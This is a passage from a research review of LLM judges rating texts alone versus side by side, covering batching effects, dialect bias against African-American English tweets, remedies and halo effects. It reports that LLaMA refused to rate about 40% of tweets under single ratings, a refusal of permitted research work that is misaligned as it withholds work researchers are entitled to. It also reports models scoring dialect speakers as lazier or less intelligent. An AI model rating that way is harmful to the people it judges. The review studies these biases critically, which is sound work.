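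Marks and Vollberg fitted curves in which the strength of feeling is proportional to the amount raised to a power, ρ. If ρ is 1, ten times the money produces ten times the feeling, and as ρ approaches 0, nearly any win produces the same feeling. The table gives the average exponents for GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, for these sums of money and for a second study of percentage changes in a share price.

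| Study | Single evaluation | Memory | Joint evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning or losing money | 0.16–0.20 | 0.34–0.56 | 0.87–0.98 |
| Share prices | 0.26–0.43 | 0.52–0.68 | 0.98–0.99 |

A £10 win gets a rating about 1.6 times as high as a £1 win with an exponent of 0.2, and about nine times as high with an exponent of 0.95. The separate ratings come close to the good-or-bad sorting that Hsee and Zhang described, while the joint ratings also reflect degrees of good and bad. All nine chat models had strongly flattened curves in single evaluation, with exponents between 0.01 and 0.37.

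Comparison did not enlarge every difference here either. In single evaluation, eight of the nine chat models tended to rate gains more intensely than equal losses. In joint evaluation, this asymmetry disappeared for GPT-5 nano, and Kimi K2.5 tended to rate losses slightly more intensely than gains. Comparison therefore seems to amplify differences if one looks only at the effect of amount, but to reduce them if one looks only at gains against losses.

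The joint ratings may not exaggerate, either. There is no correct answer for how a £10 win feels to a language model. The usual estimate of the exponent for people, based on their choices between gambles, is about 0.88. By that standard, the separate ratings were far too compressed and the joint ratings were roughly right.

Besides being able to compare outcomes, the model in the joint condition wrote a list of numbers instead of one, and writing a list may itself lead it to spread its ratings across the scale. The memory condition partly checks for this because the model still gave one rating at a time. The curves there straightened about halfway on average, though some simulated participants gave nearly proportional ratings and others hardly distinguished between amounts. A list of 40 outcomes also shows the range, and knowing the range was enough to change people's prices for CD changers.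 A prompt with two answers shows only two points on the scale, so its effect could be much weaker.

### Other tests on models

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether the prices models give for single items match the price differences they give for pairs. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $400 for one flight and $350 for another, and both cost $300. To be consistent, the model should also estimate that the traveller would be indifferent between them if the second flight were $50 cheaper. Ford and colleagues asked six models both kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels, and averaged 15 answers to each question.

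The two methods disagreed by more than chance in 42% to 88% of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly favoured opposite options in 2% to 13%. GPT-5.5 reversed its preference in only one comparison, although its prices disagreed in 40. Claude Opus 4.8 reversed its preference in six.

These are averages with margins of error, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the reversals. Of the four routes to amplification, a shift of weight between attributes is the most likely. But the questions in the two prompts also differ. One is about the most a person would pay and the other is about a price change, whereas Hsee's students named a price under both conditions. Ford and colleagues measure the size of the disagreement in either direction, so their result shows inconsistency but not that comparison made the differences larger.

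Grading many items in one prompt, which people do to save money, is another form of joint rating. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, gave models 2,000 items for each of three tasks, either one at a time or in random batches of 25. With five models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, moving the items into new batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions about harmful comments and students' short answers. Renaming the items or rewording the instructions changed far fewer. With four models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, moving the items into new batches changed 6% to 15% of decisions.

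In runs that graded each batch in nine orders, most of this variation came from an item's position and the order of its neighbours, and only 11% to 22% came from which items shared the prompt. But the shift from single items to batches was partly systematic. For the smaller models, a majority vote over fifteen random batches still disagreed with the single-item verdict on 8% to 18% of decisions. When Xie and Alanwar replaced the verdicts that a model had already written with verdicts from another batch, 7% to 23% of its later decisions changed. A model's earlier verdicts therefore influence its later ones, and the same could happen when it rates two items together.

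Little of this was visible in overall accuracy. A standard measure of how well the verdicts separate positive from negative items moved by at most 0.033, because some items shifted up while others shifted down. Xie and Alanwar also calculate that a change of context that accounts for 1% of the variance in a judge's underlying scores can flip 4.5% of decisions when the cutoff is at the median. A slight change in scores can therefore produce a much larger change in verdicts, even when the judge makes no pairwise choice.

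Batching mattered much less for star ratings of reviews, changing only 3% to 4% of decisions. A simpler explanation than evaluability is that few reviews lie close enough to the cutoff for a small shift to change the decision. Evaluability could also explain the result, since a review usually makes its rating clear without comparison, much as a grade does. But the star rating itself changed for 16% to 21% of reviews, which favours the simpler explanation.

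Two papers tested whether earlier comparisons affect later choices. In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), models learned the payoffs of options within fixed groups and then chose between options from different groups. GPT-4-Turbo tended to pick an option that had been the best in its own group over one that paid more, but only when the expected payoffs differed by only a small amount, $3. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) reports that models chose options with a higher relative value, which were only sometimes the best choice, 83% of the time after a prompt that spelled out the comparisons and 70% of the time after a standard prompt. These models are old by now, but the result suggests that comparing options explicitly can create a preference that carries over to new pairs.

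### Similar patterns, possibly different causes

People and models both become more sensitive to amounts when they see several together, but the causes may differ. Hsee's students didn't know the usual range of dictionary sizes or distortion ratings. A language model may have learned these ranges from its training text, so an attribute that is hard for a student to judge alone could be easy for a model. Tone or style may be easier for the student than for the model. We therefore can't predict from the human experiments which attributes a particular model will overweight. Repeating the experiments word for word would be a poor test, because the model's training text may include the original papers.

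In people, comparing gains with losses seems to bring out loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight. In the affect study, however, comparison mostly narrowed the gap between gains and losses for the models, and their choices showed little loss aversion. Marks and Vollberg estimated that losses counted between 0.88 and 1.59 times as much as gains, depending on the model, compared with about 2.25 times in the standard estimate for people. The opposite effects of comparison suggest that it may work differently in people and models.

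Hsee's experiment with CD changers suggests a more direct test. A researcher could add examples of weak, average and strong answers to an absolute prompt, to show the range of quality, and check whether the judge's separate ratings move towards its joint ones. If they do, the judge probably lacked information about the scale. If the gap persists, something else about seeing two items together must cause it.

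## The same message in two dialects, rated alone and side by side

If two messages mean the same thing and differ only in dialect, a judge has no good reason to rate one as lazier or less intelligent. An average gap between their scores is therefore an error, and if the gap widens when the messages are rated side by side, comparison has made the error worse. Kondapally and colleagues tested three models on pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African-American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect associated with Black Americans, and the other in Standard American English (SAE).

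### The matched-guise method

Linguists measure attitudes to dialects with *matched-guise* tests, in which people hear recordings of the same passage in two accents and answer questions about the speakers. *Aligning to What?* (2025) traces the method to a 1960 study by Lambert and colleagues. Because the words are the same, differences in the answers show what listeners associate with each accent.

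Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the test for language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They put a tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word. They did the same with the SAE version in a separate prompt and compared the probabilities. Neither prompt mentioned race.

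Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-4 associated most strongly with AAVE were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans instead of quoting a tweet, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Hofmann and colleagues call bias in response to the dialect covert and bias in response to the group's name overt. They also gave models imaginary trials in which a tweet was the defendant's only statement. The models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases with AAVE and 62.1% with SAE. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with AAVE and 22.8% with SAE.

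All of these results came from absolute prompting, so dialect bias doesn't depend on comparison. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) found the same direction of bias in ten open-weight models, all of which associated AAVE with more negative adjectives than SAE. They used 260 pairs from the same collection of tweets and measured the probability of adjectives that might matter to a landlord, a neighbour or a roommate.

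However, some tests that appear absolute still allow comparison. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5, yes-or-no questions about texts in the two dialects. On average, the share of texts the models considered professional in tone was 77 percentage points lower for AAVE. But each prompt contained ten texts, usually a mixture of the two dialects, and Xie and Alanwar's work on batches suggests that neighbouring texts can affect a verdict. The result therefore shows that newer models still penalise AAVE, but not how large the penalty would be for a text rated alone.

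### Twelve traits, three models

Kondapally and colleagues used 2,019 pairs that Hofmann and colleagues had also used. Each pair contains a real tweet in AAVE and a version that crowd workers rewrote in SAE. In one pair, the AAVE tweet begins "He up stairs right now" and ends "nite nite", while the SAE version begins "He is upstairs right now" and ends "Night night."

The rewriting changed spelling and punctuation as well as grammar, so part of a gap could come from models penalizing misspelled text. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because Hofmann and colleagues found in their own tests that single features of AAVE grammar, such as "be" for habitual actions, were enough to evoke the stereotypes. They also found that a general bias against departures from SAE could not adequately explain their results.

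Kondapally and colleagues had the models rate each tweet on six trait pairs: intelligence and stupidity, calmness and aggression, sophistication and unsophistication, politeness and rudeness, articulation and incoherence, and determination and laziness. A score of 1 meant that the tweet did not show the trait at all, and a 5 meant that it showed the trait strongly and completely. The prompt asked for numbers without reasoning. They ran each prompt five times and used the majority score.

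The three models were LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and one listed as GPT-4.0-mini, presumably OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. All three are now old. Each model rated the tweets under absolute prompting and under joint rating, where it wrote twelve scores for one tweet and then twelve for the other. Another version of both prompts labeled each tweet with its dialect.

### How much the gaps grew

Under absolute prompting without labels, the models already gave SAE tweets higher average scores on positive traits and lower ones on negative traits. Nearly all of these differences were statistically significant, but most were modest. For LLaMA, the standardised gap was below 0.5 on nine of the twelve traits. Articulation had one of the largest gaps, between 0.59 and 0.69 depending on the model, and determination had the smallest, below 0.2 for every model.

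Joint rating increased DeepSeek's standardised gaps by 51.78% on average. The number of traits with a gap above 0.5 rose from eight (67%) to eleven (91%), which was every trait except determination. The starting figure is a little uncertain, because Kondapally and colleagues say elsewhere that at least 67% of DeepSeek's traits had weak to moderate gaps. The average increase doesn't depend on the 0.5 threshold. LLaMA's gaps grew on almost all traits and GPT-4o-mini's on most.

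Readers can calculate the gaps in points from the average scores under joint rating in the appendix. Positive numbers in the table mean SAE tweets scored higher.

| Trait | LLaMA-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation | 0.81 | 0.64 | 1.48 |
| Incoherence | −1.21 | 0.58 | −1.40 |
| Sophistication | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Unsophistication | −1.26 | −0.66 | −1.41 |
| Intelligence | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
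| Stupidity | −0.69 | −0.39 | −0.85 |
| Politeness | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Rudeness | −0.78 | −0.37 | −0.58 |
| Calmness | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Aggression | −0.34 | −1.08 | −0.51 |
| Determination | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Laziness | −0.29 | −0.38 | −0.90 |

DeepSeek gave SAE tweets an average of 3.31 for articulation and AAVE tweets 1.83. Its largest gaps were in ratings of language, where spelling and punctuation could be considered relevant. It is much harder to argue that they are relevant to laziness and stupidity, where the gaps were 0.90 and 0.85 points.

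Within a pair, the gap between the two versions' scores varies a lot by trait, which the averages don't show. For the tweets that end in "Night night" and "nite nite", one of the models gave equal joint scores on six of the twelve traits, including intelligence, politeness and stupidity. But it gave the AAVE version a 5 for incoherence and the SAE version a 2, although the two say the same thing in nearly the same words.

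### Noise cancellation does not explain DeepSeek's result

If joint rating only cancelled shared noise, the standardised gap would grow, but the score gap would stay the same and the average absolute difference would fall. Kondapally and colleagues call the average absolute difference the "counterfactual fairness gap". Under absolute prompting, most of the differences were between 0.08 and 0.17 for DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, and LLaMA's were larger, up to 0.27 for incoherence. They write that the differences consistently increased under joint rating, and that GPT-4o-mini's increased on every trait.

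That counts against noise cancellation as the only cause, and the appendix averages make it possible to check DeepSeek's result in points. Kondapally and colleagues call their measure normalised but don't give the divisor. If it is four, the range of the scale, then 0.17 corresponds to an average absolute difference of 0.68 points. The gap between the averages can't be larger than that, so DeepSeek's articulation gap was probably no more than 0.68 points under absolute prompting, compared with 1.48 under joint rating.

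Articulation might have been an exception to the usual range, but even the largest difference Kondapally and colleagues cite for absolute prompting, LLaMA's 0.27, corresponds to only 1.08 points. Dividing by five instead of four would not change the conclusion. DeepSeek's joint gaps also exceed 0.68 points for incoherence, sophistication, unsophistication, stupidity and laziness. These five and articulation are the six traits for which Kondapally and colleagues call DeepSeek's increase especially pronounced.

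The same check is less conclusive for LLaMA. Its average absolute difference for politeness under absolute prompting corresponds to 0.92 points, and its joint gap was 0.60, so the gap between the averages could have grown, shrunk or stayed the same. LLaMA also had the most noise to cancel. Depending on the trait and dialect, its repeated runs agreed on 5% to 27% of prompts, while DeepSeek's agreed on 37% to 71%.

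Rounding probably explains part of the increase in the gap. Under absolute prompting, LLaMA's probabilities showed preferences that did not appear in its final scores. For traits such as intelligence and articulation, it was generally more likely to give AAVE tweets a 1 or a 2, even where the scores were similar. Such a preference can become visible in joint scores without having grown. But rounding can hide at most one point of difference in any pair. DeepSeek's articulation gap seems to have grown by 0.8 points or more, and for rounding to account for that, it would have to hide nearly a full point in almost every pair.

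DeepSeek's gap therefore seems to have really widened. The experiment had no pairs that differed in substance, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek spread all its scores further apart or gave more weight to dialect. Either way, the wider gap makes the scores less fair, because the two tweets mean the same thing and should get the same score.

### Where the pattern weakens

Side-by-side comparison doesn't produce a large gap on every trait. For determination, DeepSeek's two averages differed by 0.03 points even with the tweets side by side, and the other models' gaps were also small. Some of these gaps changed sign between the two methods, but Kondapally and colleagues don't treat this as a meaningful reversal, because the gaps were close to zero under absolute prompting. Comparison seems to amplify only preferences that already exist, and the models had little preference about determination.

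Kondapally and colleagues also tested two other LLaMA versions. The bias was in the same direction, but without labels the gaps under joint rating were smaller than for LLaMA-3.1-8B, and the researchers say that comparison did not consistently amplify the bias. If amplification varies among three closely related models, we can't assume that a new model will show it just because DeepSeek did.

GPT-4o-mini's reported average incoherence score is 2.80 for SAE tweets and 2.22 for AAVE tweets, so it appears to find SAE less coherent. But Kondapally and colleagues say that it gave SAE tweets lower scores on negative traits, and it also rated them as more articulate, so someone may have swapped the two incoherence averages.

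The other puzzle is aggression, where GPT-4o-mini's average for SAE tweets is listed as 1.20 with a standard deviation of 1.08. Scores between 1 and 5 that average 1.20 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.88, so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong. The model's largest gap in the table, 1.08 points, depends on that average. These look like clerical errors (the same appendix lists LLaMA-3.1-8B as having 3 billion parameters in one place and 8 billion in another). They don't affect DeepSeek's scores, but they make GPT-4o-mini's scores weaker support for the general claim.

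### Order, labels and refusals

The labelled joint prompt always puts the SAE tweet first. The unlabelled prompt refers only to a first and a second tweet, and Kondapally and colleagues don't say whether they swapped or randomised the order. If the SAE tweet also came first in the unlabelled prompt, a tendency to mark down the second text would look like bias against AAVE. It would also look like amplification, because absolute prompting shows one tweet at a time and the tendency would affect only the joint ratings.

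A general penalty for coming second should have lowered DeepSeek's determination score too, so the tiny gap for that trait is some evidence against one. But the penalty could be specific to certain traits. The model might, for instance, treat the first tweet as the standard for correct language and score the second lower for departing from it. Running every pair in both orders and averaging the scores would settle the question.

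In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) describe a related experiment that did run both orders. They asked ten models about men and women, or about stereotypes of them, either one at a time or as a forced choice. Forced choice produced larger preferences in nearly all combinations of model and test. Bias can therefore grow under comparison even when the order is balanced, although forced choice is a different task from joint rating.

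Both prompts ask about the "content" of tweets, but only the joint prompt also refers to people, because it tells the model to list the scores under "Person 1" and "Person 2". That could encourage the model to judge the writers, and so to draw on stereotypes about them. Replacing these headings with "Tweet 1" and "Tweet 2" would be an easy way to test this.

Labelling each tweet's dialect made the gaps smaller for DeepSeek and LLaMA when the tweets were rated alone, but larger for DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini when they were rated side by side. Kondapally and colleagues write in their discussion that labels intensified bias across all models and traits, but their results for tweets rated alone contradict this. Order may also account for part of the side-by-side effect, if the unlabelled pairs did not always start with SAE.

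Kondapally and colleagues present their finding that labels are harmful as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models were much more positive when a prompt named African Americans. The two results are compatible, because Hofmann and colleagues replaced the dialect text with the name of a group, whereas Kondapally and colleagues kept the text and added the name of the dialect. A model could have learned to say nice things about a group when asked directly and still mark down its dialect. A German study of ten models also found more bias when the prompt named the dialect, according to AIhub's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025).

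Refusals are a problem for LLaMA in particular. Under absolute prompting, it refused to rate 42% of AAVE tweets and 39% of SAE tweets, usually on the grounds that it should not profile or judge individuals. Under joint rating, it refused only 11% of pairs. Kondapally and colleagues excluded refusals from the analysis, so the two methods covered different sets of tweets. LLaMA gave absolute ratings to both tweets in somewhere between 19% and 58% of pairs, depending on how much the refusals overlapped.

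The missing tweets are unlikely to be a random sample. If LLaMA refused the most hostile-sounding tweets, for example, joint rating would have brought many of them back into the average, which might have changed the gap even if the model scored every tweet as before. A fair comparison would include only the pairs that LLaMA rated under both methods. DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini refused almost no tweets, so their results don't have this problem.

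Under absolute prompting, AAVE tweets received a 3 for stupidity 1,366 more times than SAE tweets did. Under joint rating, the difference was 4,458. These are raw counts, and the second is more than twice the number of pairs, so the counts must combine several models or runs. They are also affected by the refusals. LLaMA rated about 50% more tweets under joint rating, which alone would have raised the counts somewhat, though not threefold.

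### Training the model towards equal scores

Kondapally and colleagues tried two remedies on LLaMA-3.1-8B. The first was fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired behaviour. They trained the model to give both versions of each tweet the scores it had given the SAE version under absolute prompting. They chose the SAE scores because these were less negative, and say they did not mean to treat SAE as the norm.

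Under absolute prompting, the standardised gap shrank for six of the twelve traits. Kondapally and colleagues name the six for which it grew, so the other six must have improved. They also list which traits improved and which worsened under joint rating.

| Traits | Gap under absolute prompting | Gap under joint rating |
|---|---|---|
| Calmness, politeness, stupidity, laziness, unsophistication, incoherence | Smaller | Larger |
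| Determination, sophistication, aggression, rudeness | Larger | Smaller |
| Intelligence, articulation | Larger | Larger |

All six traits that improved under absolute prompting got worse under joint rating. The exact pattern may not be reliable, because Kondapally and colleagues give different lists of improved traits elsewhere. In the introduction, they report that fine-tuning reduced bias for intelligence, calmness, politeness, sophistication and articulation, but a figure caption lists unsophistication, stupidity, incoherence, determination and sophistication. The safer conclusion is that gains under absolute prompting did not reliably carry over to joint rating.

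One likely reason is that the training targets came from absolute prompting. The model could have learned which numbers to write after a single tweet without learning to disregard dialect in general. A joint prompt looks different, requires 24 scores instead of 12, and shows the dialect contrast that training was supposed to teach the model to ignore. If the model still associates AAVE with incoherence, placing an SAE version next to the AAVE one may make that association affect the scores again.

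With 173 pairs in the test set, each standardised gap has a margin of error of about ±0.15, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. Fine-tuning also reduced LLaMA's refusal rate to 5.46% for AAVE and 2.85% for SAE, so the fine-tuned model rated many tweets that the original had refused under absolute prompting. These additional ratings could account for part of the change in the gaps.

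Training on joint prompts, in both orders and with equal scores as the target, would address the mismatch directly. But a model that sees only pairs with equal scores might learn to give any two texts the same score, so the training set would also need pairs that differ in substance, with scores that reflect the difference.

### Telling the model to ignore dialect

The other remedy was to add two sentences to the prompt, noting that people can say the same thing in different dialects and instructing the model to keep dialect out of its scores. Kondapally and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how well this worked. In the main text, they say it reduced bias under joint rating and for several traits under absolute prompting. In a figure caption, they describe the changes as small and mixed, and say that improvements under absolute prompting did not consistently appear under joint rating.

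Part of the conflict may come from two different comparisons. The instruction could shrink the gaps under joint rating but still leave them larger than the gaps under absolute prompting. That would reconcile the claim that the instruction reduced bias under joint rating with another caption's statement that comparison continued to amplify disparities. It would not explain why the joint results are called an improvement in the main text and inconsistent in the first caption. Kondapally and colleagues consistently say that the instruction was less dependable than fine-tuning, because its effect varied with the wording of the prompt and from run to run.

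Other methods may work better. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open-weight models favoured SAE even when the user wrote in African American English. Activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs but not its weights, reduced that preference more than prompting or fine-tuning did. But the LLaMA results are a reason to test any such method under joint rating too, because a model that treats two dialects equally in separate prompts may not do so when both appear in the same prompt.

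## Do models treat opposing traits as one scale?

Kondapally and colleagues suggest a reason why models might rate two versions of a tweet further apart when they see both together. They write that models often treat opposing traits, such as politeness and rudeness, as closely related. On their account, a model that slightly prefers the SAE version rates it a little more polite and therefore a little less rude, and comparison then magnifies the preference. Models do link opposing traits, some pairs very closely. But the link only explains why a preference on one trait also appears on the other, not why comparison makes it larger, so the explanation needs another step.

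### How closely the opposing scores move together

Kondapally and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two scores in each trait pair, separately for each model and dialect. A correlation of −1 means one score falls in exact proportion as the other rises, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The table gives the correlations under joint rating, first for SAE tweets and then for AAVE tweets.

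| Trait pair | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o-mini | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, rudeness | −0.85, −0.87 | −0.85, −0.83 | −0.85, −0.83 |
| Sophistication, unsophistication | −0.85, −0.85 | −0.81, −0.76 | −0.74, −0.78 |
| Calmness, aggression | −0.78, −0.80 | −0.76, −0.72 | −0.61, −0.77 |
| Articulation, incoherence | −0.80, −0.74 | −0.48, −0.57 | −0.70, −0.77 |
| Intelligence, stupidity | −0.69, −0.70 | −0.71, −0.67 | −0.27, −0.51 |
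| Determination, laziness | −0.20, −0.21 | −0.34, −0.35 | −0.16, −0.15 |

The pattern was similar under absolute prompting. Most pairs of opposing traits had strongly negative correlations, but the correlation between determination and laziness was much weaker and sometimes absent, particularly for LLaMA. Rating the traits jointly made the correlations stronger and more similar across models.

Opposite words should get opposite scores, and Kondapally and colleagues included the opposites partly to check that the models' scores made sense. It would be more worrying if a model rated the same tweets both very polite and very rude. The weak link between determination and laziness is also reasonable, since plenty of tweets show neither. LLaMA's −0.27 for intelligence and stupidity probably reflects a lack of variation in its stupidity scores, which averaged 1.17 for SAE tweets, barely above the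 minimum of 1.

The correlations also don't measure a preference for either dialect. They compare different tweets in the same dialect, some friendly and some hostile, so a model that treated both dialects identically would still produce a strong negative correlation between politeness and rudeness. Correlating the score gaps between the two versions of each tweet would give more direct evidence. If the preference carries over from one trait to the other because the model links them, the pairs in which the SAE version scores furthest above the other on politeness should also be those in which it scores furthest below on rudeness.

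The stronger correlations under joint rating are ambiguous for a similar reason. Comparison may make a model treat the traits more as opposites, but a correlation also strengthens when the scores contain less noise or when the model spreads them over more of the scale. LLaMA also refused far more tweets under absolute prompting, so its two sets of correlations don't cover the same set of tweets.

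### One preference, two gaps

Suppose a model scores SAE tweets 0.3 points higher for politeness on average, and its politeness and rudeness scores have equal variance and a correlation of −0.83. Each extra point of politeness then goes with 0.83 points less rudeness on average, so we should expect a rudeness gap of about −0.25. The model would be biased on both traits, but both gaps would come from the same leaning.

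Combining the scores makes little difference. Subtracting rudeness from politeness increases the gap to 0.55 points, but the combined score also varies more from pair to pair. If the differences on each trait have a standard deviation of 1 point and the same correlation of −0.83, the differences on the combined score have a standard deviation of 1.91. The standardised gap is then 0.29, a little below the 0.30 for politeness alone.

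If comparison strengthened the correlation from −0.60 to −0.83, the expected rudeness gap would grow modestly, from −0.18 to −0.25. Even a perfect correlation could not push the rudeness gap past 0.3 in size, and the politeness gap would not change. DeepSeek's gaps, however, appear to have grown for both traits in two pairs, articulation/incoherence and sophistication/unsophistication.

The averages and standard deviations that Kondapally and colleagues published also allow a rough estimate of how much of DeepSeek's bias on negative traits could come from its bias on positive ones through these correlations. Multiplying a correlation by the ratio of the negative trait's standard deviation to the positive trait's gives the average change in the negative trait for each extra point of the positive one. Multiplying that by the gap in the positive trait gives the gap to expect in the negative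 trait if dialect affected it only through the positive one. The table averages the result over the two dialects.

| Trait pair | Gap in positive trait | Expected gap in negative trait | Actual gap in negative trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calmness, aggression | 0.48 | −0.48 | −0.51 |
| Politeness, rudeness | 0.57 | −0.61 | −0.58 |
| Intelligence, stupidity | 0.59 | −0.52 | −0.85 |
| Sophistication, unsophistication | 0.95 | −1.07 | −1.41 |
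| Articulation, incoherence | 1.48 | −1.17 | −1.40 |
| Determination, laziness | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.90 |

For the first two pairs, the link is enough to explain the second gap. For the next three, the negative gap is larger than expected, but noise in the scores weakens correlations, which makes the expected gaps too small.

Opposition to determination, by contrast, explains little of DeepSeek's laziness gap. The determination gap was only 0.03 points, so even a perfect link between the traits would have produced a laziness gap of about 0.03, but the actual gap was 0.90. DeepSeek seems to associate AAVE with laziness directly, which fits an old stereotype that Kondapally and colleagues included the trait to test. Laziness was also among the six traits on which comparison widened DeepSeek's gaps most, while politeness and rudeness, the most tightly linked pair, were not. We would expect the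 reverse if opposition between traits were the main cause of amplification.

Kondapally and colleagues cite Jeong and colleagues in support of the mechanism, but Jeong and colleagues had judges compare or score whole answers and did not measure traits. Their explanation is that comparison draws a judge's attention to superficial qualities, which could happen just as easily if the judge rated only politeness and never rudeness.

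### What would make a gap grow

Earlier scores may shape later ones, which would complete the explanation. In the joint prompt, politeness is fourth and rudeness eighth in each tweet's list of twelve traits, so when the model rates the second tweet's rudeness, it has already written nineteen scores, including both for politeness. If it gave the first tweet a 4 for politeness and the second a 3, it may choose a rudeness score that fits the second tweet being worse, and that score then becomes context for the next one. Under absolute prompting, the model can also see its earlier scores, but not those of a rival tweet. Xie and Alanwar's experiment with swapped verdicts makes such an influence plausible.

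If the gaps did build up this way, they should be larger further down the list, and they are. DeepSeek's average gap, ignoring sign, rose from 0.52 points on the first six traits to 1.10 on the last six, and LLaMA's rose from 0.40 to 0.84. But the last six include articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, which already had the largest standardised gaps under absolute prompting. Without these three, the second-half averages fall to 0.78 for DeepSeek and 0.59 for LLaMA. These are still higher than the first-half averages, but they rest on only three traits, all negative. Shuffling the list would separate the effect of position from the effect of the trait.

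Alternatively, the model might fit both tweets onto one shared scale. It might give each tweet a 3 for politeness when it rates them separately, but a 4 and a 2 when it rates them together, with a 2 and a 4 for rudeness. The gap grows here because the second tweet is present, and the opposition between the traits only reproduces that wider gap in the rudeness scores.

An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by varying whether the model sees one tweet or two and whether it rates politeness or rudeness first. The order matters because a later score cannot affect an earlier one. The table shows hypothetical rudeness gaps, ignoring sign, under each explanation.

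| What the model does | If the opposite trait causes growth | If the second tweet causes growth |
|---|---|---|
| Sees one tweet, rates rudeness | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sees one tweet, rates politeness, then rudeness | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sees two tweets, rates rudeness | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Sees two tweets, rates politeness, then rudeness | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the gap doubles in the third row, where the model never rates politeness, the link between the traits is not needed to explain the doubling. A further condition should replace politeness with an unrelated trait, because any additional score might change the ones that follow. A researcher could also write the politeness scores into the model's reply, 4 and 3 in one version and 3 and 3 in another, and check whether the rudeness scores change.

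### Opposition, halo and forced trade-offs

Two other causes of correlated scores can easily be mistaken for opposition between traits. One is the *halo effect*, in which an impression of an item as a whole, or of one of its traits, influences the ratings of its other traits. A judge that likes a tweet's spelling might also rate its writer as more intelligent, calmer and harder-working. The other is *ipsative scoring*, a term from psychological measurement for formats that make scores trade off against each other, such as a questionnaire on which people must divide ten points among several traits or pick the one that describes them best.

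Ipsative scores add up to a fixed total, so a higher score on one trait means a lower score on at least one other. This constraint alone produces negative correlations. If k traits have equal variance, the average correlation between them must be −1/(k − 1), which is −1 for two traits and −0.2 for six. When people divide ten points between politeness and determination, for example, the two scores have a perfect negative correlation even if the traits are unrelated.

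Correlations between traits that are not opposites can help distinguish the three.

| Source of the correlation | Politeness and rudeness | Politeness and intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite meanings | Negative | No particular direction |
| Halo effect | Negative | Positive |
| Points divided among traits | Negative | Usually negative |

The dialect prompts don't force a trade-off between traits or between tweets. For example, the model gave both the tweet ending in "Night night" and its counterpart ending in "nite nite" a 5 for politeness and a 1 for rudeness. Ipsative scoring, in which raising one score must lower another, therefore can't explain the correlations in joint ratings. Forced choice does impose a trade-off, because choosing one item means rejecting the other.

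A halo effect is harder to rule out, because a halo effect and opposite meanings would both make politeness and rudeness correlate negatively. A general impression strong enough to produce that correlation of −0.85 should probably also have produced a strong correlation between determination and laziness, but that one was weak. Still, the impression may not affect every trait. Correlations between traits that aren't opposites, such as politeness and intelligence, would be better evidence.

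Like opposition, halo can't by itself explain why bias grows overall. Suppose a model's gaps would otherwise be 1.0 points for articulation and 0.2 for politeness, and an overall impression pulls each halfway towards their average. The gaps become 0.8 and 0.4, so bias has spread from articulation to politeness, but the average gap is still 0.6. Halo would amplify the overall bias only if comparison also made the general impression more lopsided.

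### Halo in models as judges

The most careful evidence on halo comes from essay grading. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays three times each on the five competencies of ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The study was pre-registered, so its hypotheses and analysis rules were fixed before the data came in.

A good writer tends to do well on all five competencies, so raw correlations between the scores would not have been enough to show halo. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score to get a residual. If a judge that scores an essay higher than predicted on one competency tends to do so on the others too, the residuals are positively correlated,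 which suggests halo. Their average correlation was 0.264, ranging from 0.15 for two versions of Claude Sonnet to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

Whether the models show more halo than trained people depends on the comparison. The planned comparison used people who had graded English essays. Their residual correlations were between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set of essays and 0.26 on another. The models' average exceeded the pooled human figure by 0.116, just above the required margin of 0.10, but the models had graded different essays on different criteria. When Sunkavalli had eleven of the models score the same English essays on the same traits, they showed less halo than the human raters.

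| Essay set | Median of the models | First human rater | Second human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

This doesn't establish that models show less halo than people. When the analysis included only people, the same human raters' residual correlations were at most 0.26. One likely reason for the increase is that the estimate of each essay's quality now came from eleven models and two people. If a human rater thought better of an essay than the models did, all of that rater's scores for it would be above the prediction, which would look like halo. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and notes that the second comparison was added only after the direction of the first was known.

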